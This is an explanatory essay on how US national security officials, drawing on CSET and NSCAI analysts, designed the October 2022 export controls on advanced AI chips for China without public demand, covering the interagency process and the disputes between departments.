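# How US National Security Officials Made AI Policy Without Public Demand

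## The agencies, the export law and the question of public demand

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a regulation that cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). BIS is the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. The regulation came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced most people to modern AI. No public campaign had asked for it. Officials concerned with national security devised the regulation inside the executive branch and widened it over the next two years. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, that came from the same group of officials.

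In its 2022 regulation, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. The regulation restricted both those chips and the American machines and expertise that Chinese factories would need to make their own. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the regulation the most expansive export control action in decades.

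### The White House and the departments

The National Security Council (NSC) advises the president on foreign and defence policy and brings the departments to a common position. Congress created it in 1947. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The National Security Council* (2022) that people use the name loosely for the council, its staff and the whole procedure of meetings around it. The council itself consists of the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. The secretary of commerce, whose department issues the chip regulations, has no statutory seat and attends when the president asks.

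The staff has much of the influence. The national security adviser heads it, and the president appoints the adviser without a Senate vote. Neither the adviser nor the staff routinely testifies before Congress. Some observers want to change this, while others defend it, arguing that a president is entitled to confidential advice. Many staff members are diplomats, military officers and intelligence analysts on loan from their departments for a year or two. Congress has capped the policy staff at 200. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, gives the number at the end of Biden's term as 186.

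The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, an explainer from Harvard, describes how a proposal usually moves up from lower-ranking officials to the president. Junior officials from several departments may first study the idea in a working group. An Interagency Policy Committee of officials at the rank of assistant secretary then argues over the details and drafts options. Issues that it cannot settle, or that are too important for it to settle, go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-in-command of each department. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet secretaries, resolves the largest disagreements and sends the president a recommendation. The president's decision then goes back to the departments. Officials call this the interagency process. For sensitive matters, the White House can limit any of these meetings to a "small group".

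Who chairs each level of the process matters as much as the levels themselves. A member of the NSC staff may chair the policy committee, a deputy national security adviser chairs the deputies' meeting, and the national security adviser chairs the principals' meeting. An idea with a sponsor on the NSC staff therefore has a sympathetic chair at most levels, and the procedure never requires officials to tell anyone outside the government about it.

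This system produced the policies of 2022 to 2024, but it has changed considerably since. In May 2025 a senior White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the bottom-up approach "doesn't work" and was "going away". Curlee, a senior NSC official whom the White House removed in April 2025, counts fewer than 50 policy experts on the staff by that June and reports that regular meetings at the assistant-secretary level never resumed. Curlee writes as a critic, but the officials who spoke to Axios described much the same change with approval.

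BIS turns export decisions into law. It keeps the list of controlled goods, drafts the regulations, issues licences and investigates violations. The Reagan administration separated these functions from Commerce's export promotion arm in 1985. The bureau is small for the job. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reported 585 funded positions at the bureau in fiscal year 2024. Of these, 218 were in the branch that writes the rules and reviews licence applications, one more than in 2013.

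The Defense, State and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS, and each makes its own recommendation. Energy is included because it looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Treasury administers financial sanctions and the limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI that Biden ordered in 2023, but it is not one of the regular licence reviewers.

When the reviewers disagree about a licence, they follow a separate process, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021). An Operating Committee decides first, under a chair picked by the commerce secretary. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The stages below the president must finish within 90 days of the application.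 Commerce chairs all three bodies, and the other departments do not always trust it. Their officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms.

A chip rule can originate outside the department that issues it. Commerce issued the October 2022 controls, but *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of them.

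### Why chips are the place to press

Current AI models learn by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until their outputs improve. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training takes a very large number of them. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images quickly, suit this work because they do many small calculations at the same time. The processing power used to train and run a model is called its compute. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, cited a trend in which the compute for a model's final training run doubled about every ten months.

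A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can take advantage of this dependence on chips. Chips are physical objects that have to be made, sold and shipped, so they are easier to control than methods that researchers publish or software that anyone can copy almost for free.

Few companies make these GPUs. Nvidia, an American company, was their main designer in 2022, but the factories that make them are in Taiwan. Those factories depend on extremely precise machines. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan supplied 90 percent of the equipment for advanced chips, according to Rasser and Wolf. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. A chip also requires design software, purified chemicals and packaging, so making one involves suppliers in half a dozen countries.

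No country has a complete chip supply chain at home. CSIS cites a 2021 estimate from the Boston Consulting Group that a self-sufficient one would cost any country $1 trillion. Money may not be the main obstacle. Taiwan and South Korea, which have the world's leading factories, never built a full equipment industry and still rely on foreign suppliers, whose engineers work inside the factories.

China has been working hard to escape this position, and its situation has changed since 2022. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research company, that domestic suppliers will hold 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Market share doesn't measure chip quality, so a large performance gap could remain.

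### What a licence does, and how it reaches Taiwan

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, users or uses. Most goods do not need a licence. The chips in question are "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The United States had for decades barred exports to China of chips designed or modified for weapons. In 2022 it changed how it treated ordinary commercial products.

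The president's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, through which Congress delegates much of its constitutional authority over foreign commerce. Earlier export control laws lapsed repeatedly, so for most of the years from 1994 to 2018 presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. ECRA has no expiry date, so by 2022 officials could act without an emergency declaration or a new vote in Congress.

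How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials treat applications, which the regulations state in advance as a review policy. For the advanced chips controlled in October 2022, the policy was a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as close to a prohibition. The alternative is case-by-case review, which gives an application a real chance of approval. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing the licence requirement. It did so in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, under conditions that the Congressional Research Service describes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

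The chips ship from Taiwan, so an ordinary control on American exports would not cover them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. The current text, BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, contains several versions of the rule, and the one for advanced computing works in two steps.

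A chip falls under US rules if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is such a product. Second, it must be of a listed type, and the seller must know that it is going to a covered country or, in later versions of the rule, to a company headquartered in one.

If a factory in Taiwan makes a listed GPU and a trader in a third country wants to sell it to a company in Shanghai, the trader needs a licence from Washington, even if the chip never enters the United States and no American takes part in the sale. The licence is required because the factory used American equipment. Rasser and Wolf point out that every chip factory uses at least some, so the rule gave the United States jurisdiction over every such GPU in the world. BIS had used this kind of rule in 2020 against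 one company, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, and in 2022 it applied the same approach to all of China's access to a class of chips.

The rule works less well for the machines. American jurisdiction over a Dutch or Japanese tool is harder to establish, and asserting it strains diplomatic relations more. In 2022 Washington limited its machine controls mainly to American tools that had no foreign substitute. It failed to get commitments from its allies in time and went ahead without them. Officials admitted in briefings that the controls would become less effective unless other countries joined.

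### What counts as public demand

Anyone who claims that nobody demanded a policy has to define demand. "Public demand" can mean at least three different things, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

When voters care about an issue, they rank it among the country's important problems, they follow news about it, and some of them choose between candidates because of it. Politicians notice and act to win or keep votes.

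Groups may organise for a policy even when most voters have never thought about it. Trade associations, unions, churches and advocacy organisations raise money, lobby and bring their members to Washington. The test of public demand here is whether people outside government worked to get the measure adopted. A few specialists who advise officials are harder to classify, because they are outside government but give their own judgement and don't represent a membership.

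People can also take part through ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final rule. BIS invited comments on the October 2022 controls until December 12, two months after the first provisions had taken effect.

Public support for a policy is different from public demand for it. A person who tells a pollster that the United States should keep advanced chips from China is approving of a policy, perhaps on first hearing of it, without having asked for it. A large majority can support a measure that voters don't consider a priority, that no group campaigns for and that the public has no chance to comment on in time. Conversely, companies often file long technical comments on rules that the public has never heard of.

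Even the chip industry, which had the most at stake, did not initiate the 2022 controls. CSIS infers from the scramble after the announcement that at least some chip companies were unprepared, although there had been signs for a year that controls were coming. The companies complained about losing revenue and the research budgets it funds.

In 2018 an elected Congress passed ECRA, which required the president to set up a process for controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies. A defender of the process can reasonably argue that the public therefore had its say through its representatives. The law did give officials authority, but it does not establish that there was public demand for the particular measure, because it left the choice of technologies and countries largely to the executive branch. This matters because a president may lose votes at the next election for dropping a policy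 that voters wanted, but may lose none for dropping one that Congress merely permitted.

### Two claims about security policy

International relations scholars define securitization as presenting an issue as a security threat so that people accept exceptional measures or procedures. US AI policy can be used to test two claims about its effects.

One claim is that a security justification makes a policy last. Officials of both parties see China as a military rival, and a president who relaxes a control justified by security risks being called weak. The controls also rest on a permanent statute. But an administration wrote the regulations without Congress, so the next one can rewrite them the same way, and a policy that no organised group asked for may have none to defend it. To last, a policy must also keep its practical effect as well as its legal force. A licence requirement can stay in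 the regulations for years while BIS approves the sales it was meant to stop.

The other claim is that the same justification narrows what AI policy covers. ECRA concerns exports that could add to another country's military potential, and the 2022 rule lists weapons, military planning and surveillance by the Chinese state. Neither is suited to dealing with job losses from AI or accidents in American laboratories. However, security officials have sometimes stretched their mandate, and the 2022 rule also gives human rights as one of its grounds. The effect of the security route also depends on whether it displaced a broad AI policy that Congress and the public would otherwise have produced, or added a narrow policy where there would have been none.

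## Where the plan to restrict China's AI chips came from

The October 2022 regulation took a method that the first Trump administration had developed against one company and applied it to all of China. A small group of analysts had suggested the target, arguing that China's weak point was the machines that make chips. In their published papers, they advised against a broad ban on selling China the chips themselves, but the Biden administration imposed one after several of them joined it.

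### The Huawei and SMIC precedents

In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Officials were worried about Huawei's role in 5G phone networks and wanted to cut off its supply of chips, but at first they failed. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that there was a "massive gap" between the harm officials had promised and the harm they inflicted, because suppliers reasoned that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, calls the approach clumsy because American companies often use foreign factories even for chips they design themselves.

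The listing did hurt the sellers. Saif Khan, a think-tank analyst who later joined the White House, estimated that the median fall in revenue among leading American chip companies was 4 to 9 percent. Khan (2021) adds in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that Huawei began to replace them with suppliers from other countries.

In 2020 the administration tried again by expanding the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei's suppliers abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC, Huawei's most important chipmaker, complied, and the rule also covered every other advanced chip factory.

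The Commerce Department also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List that December, but a month later Khan described the controls on the company as permissive. American officials had also been pressing the Netherlands over ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and in 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship them to China.

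By the end of Trump's first term, officials had a legal tool that applied to foreign factories and one ally that had withheld a critical machine. They had used the tool and the ally's cooperation for narrow purposes, and nobody had yet tried to stop a whole country from buying a class of commercial chip.

### What the two advisory bodies recommended

Allen named two institutions outside the government as the most influential in working out what to do next. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown University opened in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker largely financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency.

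CSET first contributed through the ordinary public comment process, when Matheny responded in January 2019 to BIS's request for comments on which emerging technologies to control under ECRA. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) argued that software was a poor target because people can copy it easily and lawyers would struggle to define it. He wrote that AI chips were "not currently desirable" to control because a ban would push other countries to make their own. He considered the equipment that makes the chips a good target because a few companies in democratic countries produced it, a single lithography machine cost about $120 million, and the tools were too large and fragile to smuggle easily.

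Matheny based his warning about chips on what happened after the United States stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese engineers used a local design instead, and the machine, TaihuLight, became the fastest computer in the world in less than a year and a half. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and its Chinese competitors gained that money and technical experience.

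A year later, Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, used the same case to argue that governments should restrict chipmaking tools before chips, because a country that can still buy the tools will respond to a chip ban by building factories. Flynn thought broad chip controls might become useful after the tools were restricted, but until then supported only controls aimed at particular users and uses.

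Khan (2019) estimated in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that without advanced foreign tools, China's factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometre chips. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing, or "node", by a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Leading AI chips generally came from the 16-nanometre node or below. Khan identified lithography as the main bottleneck, including both ASML's EUV machines and the older "immersion" machines sold by ASML and the Japanese company Nikon.

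*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) combined the two halves of the plan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would, by default, refuse licences to export the critical chipmaking tools to China. Khan and Flynn estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. The same countries would keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use and refuse them only to the military and the surveillance apparatus. This would keep China dependent on imported chips and give Chinese buyers less reason to support a domestic industry.

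Khan kept to this position in January 2021. He wrote that broad controls on chips could severely and irreparably harm the American industry, and that exports for civilian use should continue. The Wire China describes CSET's scholars as calling for tighter control over both chips and equipment. For chips, that is accurate only if it means controls on selected buyers and uses.

The other institution was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in the same 2018 defence act that contained ECRA and told it to study how the United States should develop AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Abdelhady noted in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the commission urged the government early on to use export controls to protect the allies' advantages in AI hardware.

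NSCAI's final report, in March 2021, was more specific. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. The aim was to stay two generations ahead in chips. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the presumption would have turned licensing officials' long-standing practice into formal policy.

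NSCAI was as cautious about chips as CSET. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could leave the United States less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that sellers report their sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

The agreement between CSET and NSCAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials who read both reports were largely reading the same analysis. Matheny was an NSCAI commissioner while he directed CSET. NSCAI listed the same EUV components to restrict (light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers) as Khan's paper had two months earlier, and the same fallback option of controlling etching tools together with Japan and Britain.

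### The analysts join the government

Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, working at both the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls. Khan joined the NSC staff as a director for the same subject. Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, also joined the White House and later became its special adviser on AI.

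Chris McGuire came from NSCAI, where he had led research while on loan from the State Department. He started at the science office, then spent almost three years at the NSC, where he rose to deputy senior director.

Former officials told The Wire China that the group had instructions to begin work on controls as early as the presidential transition. Those instructions concerned chipmaking equipment, which the published papers had recommended controlling. The controls on AI chips were an extension of that plan.

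Administrations often hire the people who have written most usefully about a problem, and few people in Washington understood chip supply chains in this detail. But hiring them meant that advocates of controls also judged whether the controls would work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics team, led the assessments that identified the weak points in the supply chain and the legal means of exploiting them. Scepticism had to come from other departments, especially the Treasury.

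### The argument for acting early

The group's argument for acting quickly depended on a belief about AI that was still unusual in 2021. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said the administration had worked from the theory that "scaling laws" would hold. Scaling laws describe a pattern researchers had found in experiments, that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. If the pattern continued, the country with the most compute would tend to have the best AI.

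Officials also believed that a small gap would grow. Rasser and Wolf cited a trend in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every ten months. If two rivals start with equal compute and only one follows that trend, it will have about 2.3 times as much as the other after one year and 64 times as much after five. This explains why NSC officials thought that modest restrictions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later, and why they would not have expected the controls to look impressive at first.

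A 64-fold gap in compute leads to a smaller gap in model quality. In the published scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's prediction errors by roughly the same proportion, so each similar improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last. Better training methods can also make up for some missing chips. The gap would matter as much as officials feared only if further increases in compute brought abilities of great military or economic value, or if the leader could use its AI to pull further ahead.

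The argument also depends on the United States and its allies being able to withhold compute. This was its best-supported part, given the allies' control of chipmaking tools and the precedent set by earlier restrictions on Huawei.

If these claims are right, the civilian exemption in the CSET papers is hard to defend. Under Khan's proposal, a Chinese company could have bought the best AI chips and trained a leading model for commercial purposes. The buyer's stated purpose offers little protection if the danger comes from the model's general ability rather than from a particular missile programme or surveillance system. NSCAI had conceded that controls based on end use would not stop a determined adversary from obtaining technology.

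Officials also came to think that China could soon combine enough older chips to match the compute of newer ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this is why they replaced the goal of staying two generations ahead with that of getting the largest lead possible. The same belief probably also best explains why their policy went so much further than their papers.

McGuire recalled that some colleagues were completely convinced that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility. He thought the policy would do more good than harm either way. But that follows only if the controls would do little harm should compute turn out to matter less than expected, which critics of the policy doubted.

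### Would denial speed up China's own industry?

The planners themselves had raised the main objection, which was that a ban would turn some private Chinese spending on foreign chips into demand for Chinese ones. Khan calculated in 2021 that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state spent about $15 billion a year subsidising its chip industry. A subsidy programme could not easily match the demand a ban would create.

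Treasury officials made a similar case inside the government, and others have repeated it since. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* also applies it to chipmaking tools, saying that Chinese factories came to see American toolmakers as unreliable and began removing their machines from production lines. When the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) objected that American firms would lose revenue that pays for research and that China would build a self-sufficient industry faster.

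The planners replied that demand for Chinese chips is of limited use to a country that cannot make advanced ones. Matheny and Flynn argued that chipmaking tools were so difficult to build that existing controls had not led China to produce its own. Khan thought that the scarcest ingredient was practical know-how, which engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot copy from blueprints. He estimated that China would need at least a decade to produce commercial EUV machines and might never manage it, although he allowed that "a surprise is possible". Restricting many kinds of tool at once would also prevent Beijing from concentrating its money on one.

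They could also point out that China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces that goal to a 2006 government plan and reports that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden controls. This suggests that Beijing would not have been content to import even without the controls. The evidence is less convincing about China's chip factories, which had commercial reasons to prefer proven foreign machines until they could no longer count on getting them. That preference limited what subsidies could achieve, because toolmakers improve by working with demanding customers.

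The reply therefore depends on how complete the tool controls are. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the allies have kept EUV machines out of China, but the 2022 controls still let Chinese chipmakers buy the older immersion machines. CSET and NSCAI had both wanted to stop those sales. The government went further than they had advised on chips, but not as far on an important class of tools. Flynn had warned against this combination in the argument about sequence.

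### Advanced AI or China's military?

American concern about Chinese chips is older than the compute argument. In January 2017, a presidential science panel urged the government to defend the US lead in high-end semiconductors against China, according to Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017). The Trump administration acted against Huawei because of telecommunications. Khan and Flynn gave AI as one reason among several, along with drones, surveillance, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons. Under Biden, the Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up.

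These concerns are enough to explain why officials would try to hold back China's chip factories. They explain less well why officials wanted to keep the best AI chips from every Chinese buyer, including companies with no known military customers. The belief in scaling seems to explain this broader restriction. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials saw restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Much of this evidence comes from officials' recollections after AI had become far more powerful, and they have some reason to emphasise their foresight. Still, the policy they adopted fits their account better than it fits their earlier papers.

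Worry that a rival will have powerful AI is different from worry that the AI itself might be unsafe. Khan's 2021 paper discusses the safety worry in a one-page proposal to track sales of AI chips and, if necessary, cut off developers whose carelessness might set off "a race to the bottom" on safety. When McGuire listed the dangers he and his colleagues had in mind, he named military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. He also mentioned economic disruption, but as another reason for the United States to be far ahead.

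This distinction matters in the dispute over effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a possible threat to human survival. In 2023, left-wing critics argued that people from the movement had steered the United States into a technological cold war with China. Their evidence is mostly about money and careers. Open Philanthropy, which paid for CSET, grew out of effective altruism. Matheny and Flynn had both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Khan co-wrote a report from the same institute, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which thanks Matheny and Flynn for their comments.

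The people involved made these connections public, but the connections do not show that fear of runaway AI motivated the controls. The Trump administration developed the legal method without CSET's help, and CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* traces key parts of the strategy to that period. McGuire was a career civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control. The president and his cabinet, who had to approve the plan, had their own reasons for wanting to limit China's military power. The papers written with Open Philanthropy funding argued against the broad chip ban that critics attribute to them.

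With this money, CSET could pay specialists to study lithography and supply chains for two years before the new administration needed a plan. Neither the chip industry nor any voters' group was offering a comparable plan. Restrictions on chipmaking tools would probably have come anyway, since Trump officials were already pressing the Dutch to limit exports. The ban on AI chips is harder to imagine without the NSC staff who took the scaling laws seriously in 2021, several of whom CSET had trained or employed.

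## How the October 2022 controls were decided

The analysts who had joined the NSC staff won agreement within about six months for their approach inside the government. Turning it into a regulation took more than another year, because the departments disagreed about how far to go and whether to wait for allies.

Most of what outsiders know about that disagreement comes from interviews. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed former officials for their Carnegie Endowment study, and The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen officials, many of whom spoke anonymously. The New York Times' *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology* (2022) appeared six days after the regulation and quotes people who spoke before anyone knew how well the controls would work, so it is a useful check on later recollections.

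### From a strategy paper to a regulation

Officials began work on chipmaking equipment during the presidential transition. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology directorate, led by Tarun Chhabra, had described its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee had approved it. The cabinet had therefore accepted the need for some controls before the hardest arguments began. The directorate prepared its case with the Pentagon and the White House science office. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it also used informal contacts at the leading AI laboratories.

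In October 2021 the intelligence agencies began warning companies and officials about Chinese advances in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. A first plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year. At a Christmas party that December, with Russian troops gathering near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Washington immediately made it the first target of a country-wide version of the foreign direct product rule, which officials had been preparing for China.

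The accounts differ on when President Biden decided on the controls. The Wire China reports that he had approved them by early 2022, while Chivvis and Hsia describe high-level deliberations that delayed them until October. Both can be right if Biden approved the plan early and his officials then argued over its details.

The New York Times' reporting fits that reading. By March 2022 Sullivan was telling executives about the plan. Meanwhile, experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State spent months going through spreadsheets of American chipmaking tools, checking whether each could make advanced chips and whether a Japanese or Dutch company sold something comparable.

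In July, a report that SMIC had made a chip to rival some of Taiwan's complex ones angered the White House and Congress. In August the administration sent letters to American toolmakers and chip designers telling them to stop selling certain products to China. Nvidia's letter, dated August 26, covered its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, and also applied to Russia.

The government did not announce any of this, so the public first learned of the policy from Nvidia's warning to its investors. *Running Target*, a note from that September by the research firm Rhodium Group, records that Nvidia disclosed the restriction on August 31 in a filing with the stock market regulator.

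For the next month, many analysts thought the policy was a mistake because Chinese rivals would collect Nvidia's lost revenue. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* accepts that reasoning but explains that the letters were only one part of the plan. Chinese competitors might gain Nvidia's customers, but they would struggle to get their chips made, because the October 7 regulation also stopped factories anywhere from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. It restricted American tools for advanced chip factories in China, as well as the American components that Chinese toolmakers would need to build their own.

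### What the departments disagreed about

The Carnegie study puts the NSC, Defense, State and Energy on one side and Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative on the other. Treasury objected most loudly. Its secretary, Janet Yellen, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer.

Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. If so, China's AI would be equally capable whether it ran on American chips or Chinese ones, but Washington would have more leverage in later negotiations over AI if it ran on American chips. The officials did not trust Beijing, which they thought had often said one thing and done another.

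Treasury's argument that dependence gives leverage holds only if a government is willing to cut off supplies at some point. The threat also weakens as the buyer stockpiles and develops substitutes. Biden's team replied that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency and that, in the meantime, American chips would help its military and hackers build AI faster.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, also thought the dependence would not last. In *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, a June 2026 interview in The Wire China, he said China usually learns a technology, undercuts the market and then owns it. He said China still could not make comparable chips, but conceded that nobody had expected a huge gap in AI itself. So Treasury was too pessimistic about chips but had a better case on how quickly Chinese AI would advance.

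The NSC's side also had a practical reason for applying the controls to the whole country. American policy had long tried to block the Chinese military while allowing sales to civilians, and it had not worked well. According to CSIS, Chinese military supercomputer centres got around the earlier ban on selling them Intel's Xeon processors by buying the chips through shell companies, and they kept building leading machines with them. The Entity List had a similar weakness, because each listing applied to a particular company name and address. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, made it still harder to separate military and civilian buyers.

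This explanation for the chip ban is more ordinary than the belief in scaling that McGuire and his colleagues have described, and it would have appealed to officials who had no opinion on how AI models improve. Estevez, who had spent his career at the Pentagon, compared AI chips to better radar, something American forces should have and their opponents should not.

The Commerce Department's position is harder to classify. From late 2021, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her deputies argued for securing allies' cooperation before imposing controls. They warned that if the United States acted alone, American companies would lose sales as Chinese buyers turned to foreign competitors. Someone who made that argument could still want the controls, but Chivvis and Hsia report that Raimondo shared much of Treasury's outlook.

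Her public statements support both readings. In December 2023, according to Fortune (2023), she told chip executives who had lost revenue, "Such is life." A year later she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Estevez took the second remark to mean that the controls would work only for a limited time, which he also believed.

Estevez was one reason the Commerce Department did not simply defend trade. He had spent more than three decades at the Defense Department, and Raimondo recruited him for his security outlook. Three weeks after the regulation was issued, he said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that her guidance to him was to protect national security. He also said that nobody had ever asked him to balance security against trade, and that he did not coordinate his actions with the department's own trade official.

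Biden sided with the NSC. He thought it was common sense for the United States not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. But he told his staff to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow. Four people recalled that he gave a different instruction, to "go for the jugular," on economic competition with China in general.

The regulation covered a narrow range of products, which did not include the older chips used in washing machines and airbags. For the products it did cover, the ban was close to total, since it presumed denial for every Chinese buyer. According to the Carnegie study, the dispute and the lobbying also made officials more cautious about the rollout, and they planned to update the controls every year as chips improved. Treasury and Commerce had slowed the policy without changing its basic design.

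### The new aim in Sullivan's speech

Officials explained the policy publicly after they had decided on it but before they issued the regulation. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a Washington technology conference on September 16 that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

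The two aims lead to different rules. Suppose the industry introduces a new generation of chips every two years. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises with each new generation, so China may always buy what was the best available about four years earlier. If the limit stays fixed, the gap grows by one generation every two years for as long as China cannot advance on its own. When asked at the CNAS event whether the chip limit would move, Estevez said he expected to keep it where it was.

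SMIC had only recently begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, about eight years after Intel. CSIS points out that the United States blocked American equipment, even older models, from going to the factory that made them. The regulation therefore went further than a fixed limit, because it would push SMIC back from a level it had already reached.

Sullivan explained little of the reasoning behind the change. He referred to the "foundational nature" of these chips but did not mention officials' worry that China could combine older ones. Export controls took up a few paragraphs of a speech that also covered factory subsidies, immigration and alliances. He said that controls had forced Russia's army to take chips from dishwashers, and concluded that such controls could become a "strategic asset" for wearing down an adversary.

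The following month he described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. A former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration." Treasury could support keeping the list of technologies short, and the NSC could support strict controls, without the two agreeing on which technologies to control.

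### Whom officials consulted

In the same speech Sullivan promised that industry would have a chance to provide input "at the right time", though some companies had already been providing it for months. In March 2022 Sullivan, Raimondo and Brian Deese, the White House economic adviser, held a call with the heads of Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment. One executive recalled Sullivan saying that the United States wanted to freeze Chinese technology where it was, and that it would work with its allies to restrict equipment.

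The second part did not happen. The NSC later argued that it had kept its word because it had restricted only those American tools with no foreign competitor. That protected the companies from immediately losing sales to rivals, but it was not the joint action that the executive understood Sullivan to have promised.

Nvidia resisted more openly. An NSC official described lobbying by companies such as Nvidia as a "scorched-earth campaign" that included dire predictions for American industry. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia wanted no limit at all and might have had more say in setting the limit if it had accepted one.

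The toolmakers cooperated and persuaded many officials that targeted rules would be enough. They continued to do a great deal of business in China, and one person familiar with the discussions thought that allowing this "may actually have been a mistake" by the government. The Carnegie study attributes their milder stance to having less at stake in China. That is doubtful, because they hired a prominent lobbyist to fight the restrictions and Lam Research soon warned of a significant loss of Chinese sales. Estevez's explanation that the toolmakers mainly wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules is more convincing.

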